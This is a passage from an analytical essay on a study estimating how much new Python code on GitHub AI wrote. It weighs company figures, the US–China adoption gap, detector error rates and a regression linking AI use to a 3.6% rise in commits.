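|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | New code | More than 25% |
| Anthropic | Before late February 2025 | Merged lines | Low single digits |
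| Microsoft | April 2025 | Code in its repositories, possibly only in some projects | 20–30% |
| Google | May 2025 | Code suggested by AI and accepted by developers | More than 30% |
| Google | Fall 2025 | New code | 50% |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Code company-wide, no unit given | 70–90% |
| Google | April 2026 | New code | 75% |
| Snap | April 2026 | New code | At least 65% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Merged lines | More than 80% |

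### Where "41% of code" comes from

Articles about AI coding often state that AI writes 41% of all code. An early source is a 2023 interview with Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, which is best known for generating images. He said that 41% of the code on GitHub was already AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left*, which gives no evidence for the number.

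Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, argues that Mostaque took a GitHub figure about people who used Copilot and applied it to everyone. This would explain the number, but Dubach doesn't quote the original GitHub figure, so the explanation is unconfirmed. If Copilot wrote 41% of its users' code and those users produced a tenth of all new code, for example, Copilot would have written about 4% of all new code, not 41%.

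Mostaque's claim that AI had written 41% of all the code on GitHub can't be right as he worded it, because Copilot was then only about two years old and AI would have had to produce an enormous amount of code in that time. The *Science* study found a much lower share, around 5% of new Python functions in the United States in 2022.

Several unrelated figures happen to be close to 41%, which makes the claim look better supported than it is:

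- The study's preprint gives an AI share of 41% for US developers who had just joined GitHub. The published paper lowered this to 37%.
- Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. EconoTimes reports that they estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.
- The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade Amodei's 90% prediction. The chatbot gave it an F and estimated, citing industry surveys, that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production.

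The Sonar result is an estimate from memory and includes code that AI only assisted with. The chatbot's answer isn't independent evidence, because it may well repeat the same articles that spread the 41% figure.

### Does the agreement support the 29%?

Google and Microsoft probably didn't measure the same thing as the study. Functions vary in length, so a company that reports 30% of lines as AI-written could have an AI share of functions far from 29%. If the companies did measure the same thing, their figures could support the study's, because neither company used its detector.

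The two figures may also cover different kinds of AI help. Google's character-based measure counts accepted completions and leaves out pasted text. The study's detector mostly misses short completions, but it can recognise a whole function pasted from ChatGPT. If Pichai's figure came mainly from completions, any match with the study's figure would be largely a coincidence.

The difference in dates matters less for the company statements from spring 2025. Google's figure rose from more than 25% in October 2024 to more than 30% in May 2025, so a few months' delay probably accounts for only about five percentage points. The difference mattered more by the time the paper was published. Google's figure had already reached 50% when *Science* accepted the paper in December 2025, so the paper's "Currently" figure no longer agreed with the newest company figures.

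The comparison also depends on which companies one picks. Anthropic's share of merged lines was in the low single digits until it launched Claude Code in February 2025, weeks after the study's data end. Daniotti and colleagues couldn't have known this, because Anthropic published the figure after their paper came out. The figure may also be too low, because Anthropic's tracking may have missed code that its staff were then copying from chatbots into their editors. Still, Google's figure was more than 25% and Anthropic's was under 10% at about the same time, and only Google's is close to the study's 29%.

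Dubach makes a similar argument, noting that three figures fall between 25% and 30%: Google's "more than a quarter", the study's roughly 30%, and 26.9% from DX, a company that analyses developers' work. But his post, last updated in October 2026, uses Google's statement from 2024. If Google's figure for April 2026 is used instead, the three figures no longer agree. The 2024 figure is the right one to compare with the study, but it can't show that AI's share was still between 25% and 30% two years later.

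The true rates may also differ. Google and Microsoft sell AI coding tools, encourage their own engineers to use them, and benefit when the public hears that their engineers do. The study's US developers include students, researchers and hobbyists, some of whom had to find and pay for their own tools. But large companies have a lot of old, strictly reviewed code, where AI may be harder to use than in a new hobby project. These differences could cancel out and produce similar percentages.

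Google's October 2024 statement, the closest in date to the end of the study's data, still gives the 29% estimate modest support. Substantial AI coding is less likely to have been confined to hobby projects and coursework if at least one large company was also reporting a considerable share. Google's figure would have been hard to reconcile with an AI share of 2% or 80% in public Python code without a special explanation, but it is compatible with 20% or 40%. The comparison therefore does not narrow the range of 20% to 35% that the detector's possible errors allow.

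A company could test the 29% much more directly by running the study's detector on its own Python functions. Google Research describes extensive logs of how Google's engineers work, and such records could show which functions came from AI. Comparing the records with the detector's results would show how often the detector was wrong on professional code from 2024, and would give an AI share in the same unit as the study's.

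## Why did the United States lead and China trail?

At the end of 2024, AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States and 12% in China. The economics blog post *Who is using AI and how much?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) expressed surprise that China didn't do better. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that blocked access and censorship held back AI use in China and Russia. The gap is probably real, because the detector would have to fail badly on Chinese code to produce a false gap this large. The evidence that blocked access and censorship caused it is mixed.

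### How each country's share grew

The last column of this table is a rough estimate of how far behind the United States each country was in time. It assumes that the US share grew by 10 percentage points a year, about the average from 2022 to 2024.

| Country | Preprint | Published figure | Time behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% | 29% | – |
| France | 23.2% | 24% | 6 months |
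| Germany | 24.3% | 23% | 7 months |
| India | 21.6% | 20% | 11 months |
| Russia | 15.4% | 15% | 17 months |
| China | 11.7% | 12% | 20 months |

The United States took the lead early and kept it, with France and Germany next. India lagged at first but rose quickly from 2023, and by the end of 2024 it was three or four points behind France and Germany. China and Russia rose more slowly.

The Complexity Science Hub gives France 24% and Germany 23%, but the summary that Daniotti and colleagues published in *Science* in February 2026 has them the other way round.

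The US lead over China grew by about 12 percentage points or more between 2022 and the end of 2024, although that summary also describes the US lead as narrowing. The US share was only about 5% in 2022, so its lead over any other country was at most about five points. At the end of 2024, the US led China by 17 points and France by five. Its lead over India or the European countries may have peaked in 2023 or 2024 and then shrunk.

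### How precise the country figures are

According to the preprint, the researchers sampled at most 2,000 developers per country per year outside the United States to reduce computation. Part of any year-to-year change may come from which developers they happened to draw.

*Data from* includes a file with the corrected AI share and its standard error for each country and year. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary between random samples. If the detector's error rates are right, the true value lies within about two standard errors of the estimate in 95% of samples.

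A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the sampling error would be. Suppose each of 2,000 developers in China wrote one function. As before, suppose the detector catches 95% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 12% of the functions, the detector would flag 15.8% of the total. The standard error of that percentage is √(0.158 × 0.842 / 2,000), or 0.8 percentage points. Correcting for the detector's mistakes raises the standard error to 0.9 points, so the estimate would be 12% plus or minus 1.8 points.

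In a real sample, having several functions per developer would make the estimate more precise, but a few very productive developers could dominate the total and make it less precise. If the sample were only as informative as 500 independent functions, the margin of error would be 3.6 percentage points.

The 17-point gap between China and the United States is much larger than the margin of error. The one-point gap between France and Germany is well within it and may well be chance. Russia's three-point lead over China is also uncertain, since the margin on the difference between two samples of that quality would be about five points.

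### Blocked access and VPNs

Daniotti and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low shares in China and Russia. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic block users there, which limits access to good models, and censorship reduces local use. They add that many people get around the barriers with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

The study they cite on this point, *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024), is evidence that the barriers were weak, at least for scientists. It looked for signs of ChatGPT in the abstracts of scientific preprints, using a classifier trained on abstracts from before and after ChatGPT polished them to learn which words ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". By August 2023, the classifier found signs of ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries where ChatGPT was legally available.

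Chinese substitutes are unlikely to explain this result. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major legal chatbot in China, didn't open to the general public until the end of August 2023. In ChatGPT's early days, people needed an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country to open an account, but they could buy both, or buy a ready-made account. Others connected through intermediaries.

Demand for help with English could have hidden an effect of the restrictions. Chinese scientists often publish in a foreign language, so they might have used ChatGPT even more if it had been legal. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English isn't an official language. ChatGPT use was still slightly higher in the countries with restrictions.

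Programming may be different, because a scientist can polish an abstract in a few minutes, once per paper, while a programmer who wants AI to write a third of her functions needs it many times a week. A slow or unreliable connection is therefore a bigger nuisance for her. She also doesn't need ChatGPT to publish her work in another language. Bao and colleagues warn that scientists may be more motivated than other workers to get around the rules.

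The preprint cites the same research as evidence that sanctions aren't a strong barrier for individuals, but suggests that they may matter more inside companies. A student can buy an account from a stranger, but a company's lawyers would probably object to employees doing the same. That caution could lower the AI share in public code too, because some developers contribute to open-source projects as part of their jobs.

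Access can't explain the whole gap between the United States and China. The main American services were available in France, Germany and India, but their shares were still five to nine points below the US figure. If China would have reached the same level with open access, the restrictions account for eight to 12 of the 17 points. The other five to nine need an explanation that also applies to countries without restrictions.

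### American models and the English language

Wachs said in the Complexity Science Hub's press release that the US lead was no surprise because the leading language models came from there. Being close to the companies that make AI tools could help American developers, who may hear about new products earlier, work for employers that sell them, or know people who use them.

There is some evidence that companies selling AI coding tools use them more. Robbes and colleagues found files belonging to coding agents in 25.8% of Microsoft's projects on GitHub, compared with 17.2% across the 20 organisations with the most projects in their sample. Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot, so it has an obvious reason to use such tools. But this doesn't show that other programmers in the United States are more likely to use them.

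Language may matter as well. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 70% on a general knowledge test in English and 50% in Japanese. The gap fell from 20 points to nine with GPT-4o, released in 2024. A programmer who described a task in Chinese or Russian in early 2023 may therefore have got worse results than one who wrote in English, although the test didn't measure programming.

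Microsoft thinks better support for Japanese helps explain why AI use in Japan has since grown quickly. Developers there uploaded changes to GitHub 129% more often in early 2026 than a year before, compared with 78% more often worldwide. Language could also have helped India catch up, since many Indian programmers work in English, but it doesn't explain why India lagged at first.

The preprint lists privacy and other regulation as another possible reason for the US lead. The published version's discussion of China and Russia focuses on access and censorship instead. Neither version tests these explanations against each other, which would be hard with only six countries.

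### Developers on Gitee

Some of the gap could come from studying only GitHub. China has a rival platform, Gitee, and Daniotti and colleagues warn that leaving it out may distort their estimate. The 12% figure covers public work on GitHub by people who say they are in China, and they may not be typical of Chinese programmers.

The direction of this error isn't clear. Chinese developers on GitHub may have more foreign contacts and more experience with VPNs than those who work only on Gitee, so they may find it easier to use ChatGPT. In that case, the national AI share would be below 12%. But Gitee users might work for companies that adopted Chinese AI tools early, which could put the national share above 12%.

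Code on Gitee could close the gap only if AI wrote a much larger share of it than of the code on GitHub. If half of all public Python functions by Chinese developers were on Gitee, AI would have had to write 46% of the functions there, almost four times the share on GitHub, for the combined share to reach 29%. If AI had written 20% of the functions on Gitee, the combined share would be 16%.

VPNs distort the location data less than one might expect, because someone in Shanghai who connects through California is still counted in China if their GitHub profile lists Shanghai. But if people who use blocked services are more likely to hide where they live, the sample would miss some of the heaviest AI users in China.

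Countries may also differ in how many of their developers are new to GitHub. In the United States, newcomers have a higher AI share than long-time developers. A country with many newcomers could therefore have a higher AI share than another country even if developers with the same experience used AI equally in both. Some of India's rise could have come from new developers joining rather than existing ones using AI more.

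### Could the detector miss more AI code in China?

In the preprint, the researchers corrected all six countries' figures with the same two error rates. The detector reads comments as well as code, so its error rates may differ when the comments are in Chinese or Russian.

The AI examples probably contained few Chinese comments, because the researchers gave the models instructions and descriptions in English. The human examples were randomly selected from GitHub and could have included some. If so, the detector may have learned to treat Chinese text as a sign of a human author, and would then miss functions that a chatbot wrote and commented in Chinese. Programmers in China may also have used more models from Chinese companies, and the detector wasn't trained on code from those models.

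The detector could also overestimate China's share. Some detectors of AI-written prose wrongly flag work by people who aren't native English speakers. If the GitHub detector similarly flags careful, formal English comments, it would label too much human code from China as AI-written, and the true AI share would be below 12%.

The table shows how different error rates in China would change the estimate. The first row uses the rates from the earlier example, and the others keep the same flagged rate of 15.8%. The US share stays at 29% throughout.

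| AI-written functions caught | Human functions wrongly flagged | AI share in China | Gap with the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 12% | 17 points |
| 70% | 5% | 17% | 12 points |
| 95% | 2% | 15% | 14 points |
| 70% | 2% | 20% | 9 points |
| 95% | 8% | 9% | 20 points |
| 42% | 5% | 29% | None |

If the detector caught only 70% of AI-written functions in China, the AI share there would be (0.158 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 17%, and most of the gap with the United States would remain. With the false positive rate unchanged, the gap would disappear only if the detector missed 58% of AI-written functions in China and just 5% in the United States. An error that large seems unlikely, since much of the code itself looks the same whatever language its author speaks. Several smaller errors together could still cut the gap roughly in half.

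Other researchers can check part of this with the deposited data. They can estimate the detector's false-alarm rate from how often it flags Chinese functions written before AI tools were common, as with the US code from 2020.

Bao and colleagues checked their own classifier this way. In one set of preprints from before ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged 2.8% of those from countries without legal access to ChatGPT and 4.5% of those from countries with access. A similar difference on GitHub would matter little. If the false positive rate in China were 3% instead of 5%, the AI share there would be about 14%.

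Old code can't show how much AI-written code the detector misses. To measure that, researchers would need functions that language models wrote in response to Chinese and Russian prompts, with comments in those languages.

### What other usage data show

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It takes anonymised data on the use of its own products and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. The table shows these estimates beside the study's figures.

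| Country | AI share of Python functions, end of 2024 | People using AI, first half of 2025 | People using AI, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| France | 24% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Germany | 23% | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| India | 20% | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Russia | 15% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| China | 12% | 15.4% | 16.4% |

China and Russia are well below the United States on both measures, but the rest of the ranking differs. In the general population, France is far ahead of the United States, and Russia is behind China, whereas on GitHub Russia was slightly ahead. The United States ranked only 24th in the world in the second half of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use AI most where companies develop it.

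Both rankings can be right, because Microsoft counts AI users among all working-age people, most of whom don't program. If 10 of 1,000 working-age people write code and nobody else uses AI, Microsoft's figure can't exceed 1%, even if AI writes half of those programmers' functions.

Anthropic found that India, for example, accounted for 5.8% of the use of its chatbot service, Claude.ai, in November 2025, second only to the United States. But Anthropic also publishes an index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. India scored 0.28 and ranked 98th of 116 countries, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026).

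However, Indian users do a lot of programming, and web development is more common among them than average. Anthropic also reports that people in countries with low use tend to use Claude more for coding. India can therefore score low on the index and still get a fifth of its new Python functions from AI.

The United States ranks higher on Anthropic's index than in Microsoft's ranking. In February 2026, Anthropic placed it fifth, behind Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg and Switzerland. This comparison is less useful for China because Anthropic blocks access from there. A low count of Claude users in China would mostly reflect the ban and the use of VPNs, and would be weak evidence of how much code other AI models write there.

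Daniotti and colleagues note that surveys of companies, which cover AI more broadly and began before today's chatbots, also found lasting differences between countries. Their levels of AI use aren't comparable with the AI share, because a company with just one AI program that sorts invoices may count as an AI user.

### China after DeepSeek

The study's data end just before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models much better known. Wachs said breakthroughs like DeepSeek's could close the gap quickly. Programmers in China can now use a strong domestic model without a VPN or a foreign phone number, which removes much of the barrier he and his co-authors described.

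People in countries with restrictions did take up DeepSeek, most strongly in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus (Microsoft, 2026). But Microsoft's estimates show China falling further behind the United States in overall AI use. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by one percentage point in China and five in the United States, widening the gap from 11 points to 15. In Russia, the number of users grew by about a quarter, from a low level.

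The figure for China may be too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's data have limited coverage in Russia and parts of China, which makes the estimates for both countries less certain. The estimates also don't measure changes in programming. Chinese developers could have switched from writing code by hand to using DeepSeek every day while AI use in the rest of the population changed little.

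Later counts of coding agents may not help answer this question. Robbes and colleagues compare adoption between organisations, project topics and programming languages, not between countries. Researchers could add developers' profile locations to such a count, but it would still miss agents that leave no traces on GitHub. If Chinese tools mark commits less often than Claude Code does, China would appear to lag even if its developers used agents just as much.

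Updating the comparison with newer code would require retraining the detector on examples from the models that people in each country use. In the *AICD Bench* tests, a detector misclassified DeepSeek's code as human-written far more often than OpenAI's. As Chinese programmers move from ChatGPT to domestic models, a detector trained only on OpenAI's code could miss more of their AI use each year and make the gap look larger than it is. The updated estimate for China should also include code from Gitee.

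## Did developers produce more when they used more AI?

US developers made slightly more commits in quarters when AI wrote more of their code. A rise in AI's share from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The link is probably real, but part of it may exist because developers use AI more when they are already busy. Commits are also only a rough measure of how much useful software someone produces.

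### How the regression works

Daniotti and colleagues couldn't simply compare heavy AI users with light ones, because the two groups differ in other ways. A professional who works on public projects all day makes more commits than a student who posts one project a year, whether or not either of them uses AI. The researchers therefore used a fixed-effects regression, a statistical model that compares the same developer at different times while removing trends common to all developers. The preprint gives the equation, written here with *i* for the developer and *t* for the quarter:

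ln(*N*ᵢₜ + 1) = *β* × *y*ᵢₜ + *η*ᵢ + *τ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

- *N*ᵢₜ is the number of commits the developer made in the quarter. The logarithm turns differences into proportions, and adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero.
- *y*ᵢₜ is the developer's AI share in that quarter, from 0 to 1.
- *β* is the number the researchers want to estimate. It gives the change in log commits when the AI share goes from 0 to 1.
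- *η*ᵢ is the developer fixed effect. It absorbs everything about a developer that stays the same throughout, such as a habit of saving work often.
- *τ*ₜ is the quarter fixed effect. It absorbs whatever changed every developer's output by the same proportion in that quarter, such as a holiday season.
- *ε*ᵢₜ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

Suppose Ana makes 100 commits in one quarter and 110 in a later one, while her AI share goes from zero to 40%. Ben makes 20 and then 21, and never uses AI. The model compares each of them only with their own record, so it doesn't matter that Ana makes five times as many commits as Ben. It treats Ben's 5% rise as common to everyone. Ana's commits rose by almost 5% more than that, and the model attributes the difference to her AI use. This gives a *β* of about 0.12, close to the study's estimate.

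The preprint's regression covers 287,110 developer-quarter pairs, or roughly three per developer. Developers who appear in only one quarter add nothing to the estimate of *β*, because they have no second quarter to compare. Those who stopped contributing before 2021 add little, because their real AI share was zero throughout. The result therefore depends mostly on developers who kept posting code while their AI use changed.

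A quarter without commits has no AI share, so it presumably drops out of the data. If a chatbot helps someone publish a project in a quarter when they would otherwise have published nothing, the regression doesn't include that gain.

### Measuring one developer's AI share

The detector classifies functions, but the regression needs an AI share for each developer in each quarter. In the preprint, the researchers calculated it in four steps:

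1. They sorted a developer's functions by date.
2. They averaged the detector's results over a moving window of eight functions and corrected the average for the detector's errors.
3. They matched each commit to the window closest to it in time. A commit that changes only a settings file therefore still gets an AI share, taken from the functions that the developer wrote around then.
4. They averaged these AI shares over all the developer's commits in the quarter.

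A window of eight functions covers a few weeks for someone who writes 30 functions a quarter, but a year for someone who writes two. If the less active developer starts using ChatGPT in January, some windows for the previous autumn will already include AI-written functions, and some for the spring will still include older human-written ones. The measured AI share then rises gradually, although the real change was sudden.

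The researchers chose a window of eight functions as a compromise, because a wider window would blur the timing more and a narrower one would average over too few functions. *Data from* contains AI shares calculated with windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 functions, so others can try different sizes.

### What the 3.6% means

Dividing the published figures, 0.036 by 0.29, gives a *β* of about 0.12. A developer who would make 100 commits in a quarter without AI would make about 104 with an AI share of 29%. For someone who would make 10, the increase would be less than half a commit, which is too small to see in one person's record and shows up only in data on many thousands of developers.

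Taken at face value, the equation predicts that someone whose AI share goes from zero to 100% will make 13% more commits. This prediction is much riskier because it assumes that each additional point of AI share makes the same proportional difference. Daniotti and colleagues did look for thresholds, such as a benefit that appears only with heavy use, and found little evidence of any.

The 3.6% in the published abstract is the difference between developers' predicted quarterly output at an AI share of 29% and their predicted output without AI. The abstract's wording, that output "consequently increased by 3.6%", could also suggest that American developers were making 3.6% more commits in 2024 than a few years before, but the regression's quarter fixed effects remove the overall trend. If every developer's output had fallen by 10% for some unrelated reason, the estimate would still be 3.6%.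 The figure is also an average, and the gain came entirely from experienced developers.

The preprint put the increase at 2.4%. The AI share hardly changed between the two versions, so *β* must have risen by about half, from 0.08 to 0.12. (The preprint's results table gives 0.073, which implies an increase of 2.2% at its AI share of 30.1%.) The published paper's main text doesn't explain the change. The researchers had cut the number of functions by about five-sixths, which changed the data behind every developer's AI share. They may also have used wider windows, which tend to produce larger estimates, but this is a guess.

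Random variation alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the preprint's estimate and the published one. The standard error in the preprint's table implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 3.0%, and the published estimate lies outside it. Decisions about which data to include therefore seem to matter at least as much as the margin of error.

### Why the authors think 3.6% is too low

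Eight functions give a very noisy measure of a developer's AI share. Suppose AI writes 29% of someone's functions, and the detector has the error rates from the earlier examples (95% and 5%). Over eight functions, the measured share would typically be off by about 18 percentage points. With 20 functions, the typical error would be about 11 points.

Such errors make AI look less useful than it is. Say a developer's real AI share is 30% in two consecutive quarters, but the measured share is 15% in one and 45% in the other. The regression treats this as a 30-point rise in AI use that had no effect on output. Mixed in with real changes, many such cases pull *β* toward zero, which statisticians call attenuation bias. In a simple regression with random errors, the size of the bias is:

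estimated *β* = true *β* × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

*V* is the variance of the real AI share and *E* is the variance of the errors. In a fixed-effects regression, only changes within the same developer's record count towards *V*. If those changes were typically 18 points, about as large as the errors with windows of eight functions, the estimate would be half the true value, and the 3.6% would correspond to a real figure of around 7%. With windows of 20 functions, it would be about 70% of the true value. These numbers are illustrations, and the bias is smaller for prolific developers because their quarterly figure averages several windows.

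If random error was shrinking the estimates, they should grow in wider windows, where errors average out. In the preprint, the researchers tested this on developers with at least 20 functions by running the same regression with windows of different widths, up to 20. The estimates for both commits and new combinations of libraries grew as the windows widened. In the published paper, the researchers also corrected the estimates for measurement error, which raised them "substantially", but the main text doesn't give the corrected figures.

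Daniotti and colleagues conclude that their results are probably lower bounds. Their conclusion is convincing for the statistical link between AI use and commits, but less so for the effect of AI. Random error shrinks the whole link, including any part that AI didn't cause, and correcting for it enlarges that part too. If half of the 3.6% came from developers using AI more when they were busy, a correction that doubled the estimate to 7.2% would leave a real effect of 3.6%, which matches the uncorrected figure only because the two errors happen to cancel. Wider time windows reduce noise, but they may also pick up slow changes in a developer's career.

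### A test on code from before AI tools

Systematic errors in detecting AI-written code can create a false link between AI use and output, whereas random errors hide a real one. For example, a developer who starts to take a project seriously might write tidier code with longer descriptions, and also make more commits. If the detector mistook this code for AI's, AI use would appear to raise output even if the developer had never used AI.

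To check this, the researchers ran a placebo test, which applies the same method where the real effect should be zero. They reran the regression on only the quarters before 2022, when nearly every function the detector flagged was a false alarm. A few flags may have been correct, because GitHub had released the Copilot preview in June 2021. If false alarms were correlated with higher output, *β* would have been positive.

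In the preprint, *β* for commits in this period was −0.108, with a standard error of 0.086. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.06, so the result is compatible with no link. The top of the interval is slightly below the preprint's main estimate of 0.073. So if false alarms followed the same pattern after 2022 as before, they probably don't explain the extra commits.

### Busy quarters and new projects

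The placebo test can't show whether developers use AI more when they are already producing more, because hardly anyone had an AI tool before 2022. The fixed effects don't rule this out either. They remove constant differences between developers and trends that all developers share, but not temporary changes in one developer's work, such as a deadline in the spring quarter.

Because the estimated effect is small, a weak tendency to use more AI in busy quarters could account for all of it. Even if AI had no effect on output, a developer might make 2.4% more commits than usual in busy quarters and, being short of time, get 20 percentage points more of her functions from a chatbot. The regression would then give a *β* of about 0.12, the same as in the study.

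New projects could have a similar effect. A developer starting a project has many whole functions to write, which chatbots do well, and may commit every small step. A year later, the same developer may be looking for bugs in a large program, making fewer commits and having less need for a chatbot. There is good evidence that programmers choose AI for some tasks and not others. In an experiment by the research organisation METR, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026).

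The bias could also go the other way, making the regression understate the benefit of AI. People may ask a chatbot for help when they are stuck or learning something unfamiliar, so AI use would coincide with low output. A developer who gets a new job might use AI all day on private code and have less time for public projects. The study would then detect AI in the few functions she still posts, alongside a fall in her commits.

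More recently, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) addressed this problem more directly in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using Microsoft's records and public traces to identify when each started using an AI tool. They matched each of these developers with one who, in the same calendar week a year earlier, had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks. They also checked that the two groups' output had followed the same trend beforehand, and tried the method on coding tools that don't use AI. Matching makes it less likely that a burst of activity explains both the adoption of the tool and the extra commits, but it can't rule out the effect of a project that began in the same week.

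The regression in Daniotti and colleagues' preprint includes no such matching. However, their deposited data include lagged AI shares (values from earlier periods), which other researchers could use to test whether a developer's AI share rises before their output does. A rush of work in April can't have caused heavy AI use in January, but a project that lasted from January to June could still have raised both AI use and output.

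Daniotti and colleagues write in their results section that AI use "is associated with" more commits, which is all the regression alone supports. But in their summary for the printed issue they write that it "increases productivity", and the Complexity Science Hub's press release also describes AI as boosting productivity. Some of the 3.6% probably is an effect of AI, since most randomised trials of coding tools, which don't have the busy-quarter problem, also find gains.

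### Commits as a measure of output

Even if AI caused all the extra commits, it might not have caused 3.6% more useful work. The number of commits also depends on how often people save their changes, which AI may alter. A programmer who used to build a function in three steps, with a commit after each, may paste the finished version from ChatGPT and commit once. Her output would appear to fall by two-thirds. If she later fixes two bugs in the pasted function in separate commits, her output would appear unchanged, although a function that worked the first time would have been better.

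Daniotti and colleagues partly address this by counting two narrower kinds of commit. Commits that change several files usually require a developer to understand how parts of a program depend on each other. Commits that add a library usually introduce something the program couldn't do before. Both also increased by 3.6%, so the result doesn't come only from trivial edits. These commits still vary a lot in value, since renaming one variable can change 10 files.

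The authors concede that the time developers need to finish a task is arguably a better measure than the number of commits. They also leave code quality to future research, which could examine how developers resolve reported problems, whether projects accept proposed changes, and how much of the code has automated tests. All of these would require new data.

The study also doesn't account for effects on co-workers. If one developer uses AI to propose twice as many changes, a colleague may have to spend time reviewing them instead of writing code. The first developer's commits go up and the colleague's go down, but the regression doesn't connect that drop to the first developer's AI use. It would also miss any benefits to colleagues, such as clearer documentation produced with AI.

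Demirer and colleagues found that after developers adopted autocomplete, the kind of tool that Copilot was in 2022, they wrote 228% more lines of code, made 36% more commits and published 10% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program with a version number and a list of changes. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still have to do at each stage after writing code, such as checking it and deciding what to publish.

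Commits can therefore understate how much more code people write with AI and overstate how much more software they finish. If the 3.6% rise in commits shrank in the same proportion as the autocomplete result, releases would rise by only about 1%. The comparison is very rough because the two studies define AI use differently and Demirer and colleagues found a much larger effect on commits. Still, it suggests that an extra commit may be worth less than an average one, whereas the Complexity Science Hub authors treat them as equal when they put a dollar value on the extra code.

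### New combinations of libraries

Daniotti and colleagues also examined whether AI helps developers do things they haven't done before, based on the libraries those developers import. If a developer who has only analysed data starts importing a library for building websites, she has probably moved into a new kind of programming. The researchers focus especially on combinations of libraries, which describe a program more closely than any single library does and had been treated as a sign of innovation in earlier research on Python.

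In the published paper, an AI share of 29% was associated with 2.7% more new combinations of libraries. The preprint also distinguishes between libraries that were new to the developer and those that were new to everyone in the data. In both cases, the researchers counted from 2019, so a library that someone had last used in 2017 would count as new.

| What the researchers counted | *β* in the preprint | Increase at an AI share of 30% |
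|---|---|---|
| Different libraries | 0.111 | 3.3% |
| Different combinations | 0.063 | 1.9% |
| Libraries new to the developer | 0.070 | 2.1% |
| Combinations new to the developer | 0.108 | 3.2% |
| Libraries new to the whole dataset | 0.018 | 0.5% |
| Combinations new to the whole dataset | 0.098 | 2.9% |

The estimate for libraries new to the whole dataset is the only one that isn't statistically significant. This pattern fits how language models work. A model trained on thousands of programs that use popular libraries can easily generate code that combines two of them, but it has few examples to draw on for a library that hardly anyone has used.

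The researchers worried that chatbots might just be adding obscure packages that nobody needed, so they repeated the analysis with only the 5,000 most common libraries (or the 5,000 most common combinations, according to a figure caption in the paper). The results hardly changed. They also sorted the libraries into 124 broad groups and counted new groups instead. Under this stricter test, adding a database to a charting program still counted as new, but swapping one charting library for another did not. The results were again similar.

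These checks make it likely that the new combinations involve real changes in what the programs do. It is less clear that AI made developers more inclined to try new combinations. If every commit had the same chance of containing one, 3.6% more commits would produce about 3.6% more new combinations, which is more than the 2.7% increase in the study. The preprint's equation has no term for the number of commits, so it can't distinguish a greater tendency to explore from a higher level of activity. New combinations become harder to find as a developer uses up the obvious ones, so 2.7% might still be more than extra activity alone would produce.

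The placebo test is also less reassuring for libraries than for commits. Before 2022, *β* for library combinations new to the developer was 0.066, more than half the preprint's main estimate of 0.108. With a standard error of 0.045, it isn't statistically different from either zero or 0.108. The detector's false alarms could therefore account for part of this result.

New projects are a bigger problem here too, because developers import most of a program's libraries at the start. Someone who decides to build her first website will need unfamiliar libraries and may well ask a chatbot how to use them. AI may have made the project possible, or she may have already chosen it and would otherwise have learned the libraries from a manual. The deposited data record commits, AI shares and new libraries separately for each project, so other researchers could check whether the link also holds within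 projects already under way.

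## Why do other studies of AI coding find different effects?

Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their 3.6% gain is smaller than those in most trials and natural experiments. Results elsewhere range from a 19% increase in task time with AI to a 180% increase in commits. The studies covered different tools and people, and only some counted commits.

### Copilot trials from 2022 to 2024

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first controlled experiments. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. The other 50 could use anything else, including web searches. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction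 was wide, from 21% to 89%.

Writing a small web server is easy for AI because the public code that language models learn from contains many examples. The programmers also started almost from scratch and earned more if they finished sooner. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, used a task closer to ordinary work. They gave 96 Google engineers ten unfamiliar files with 474 lines of code and asked them to add a service that records messages from a made-up product. Engineers with Google's AI features took about 21% less time, though the researchers warn that the confidence interval is large.

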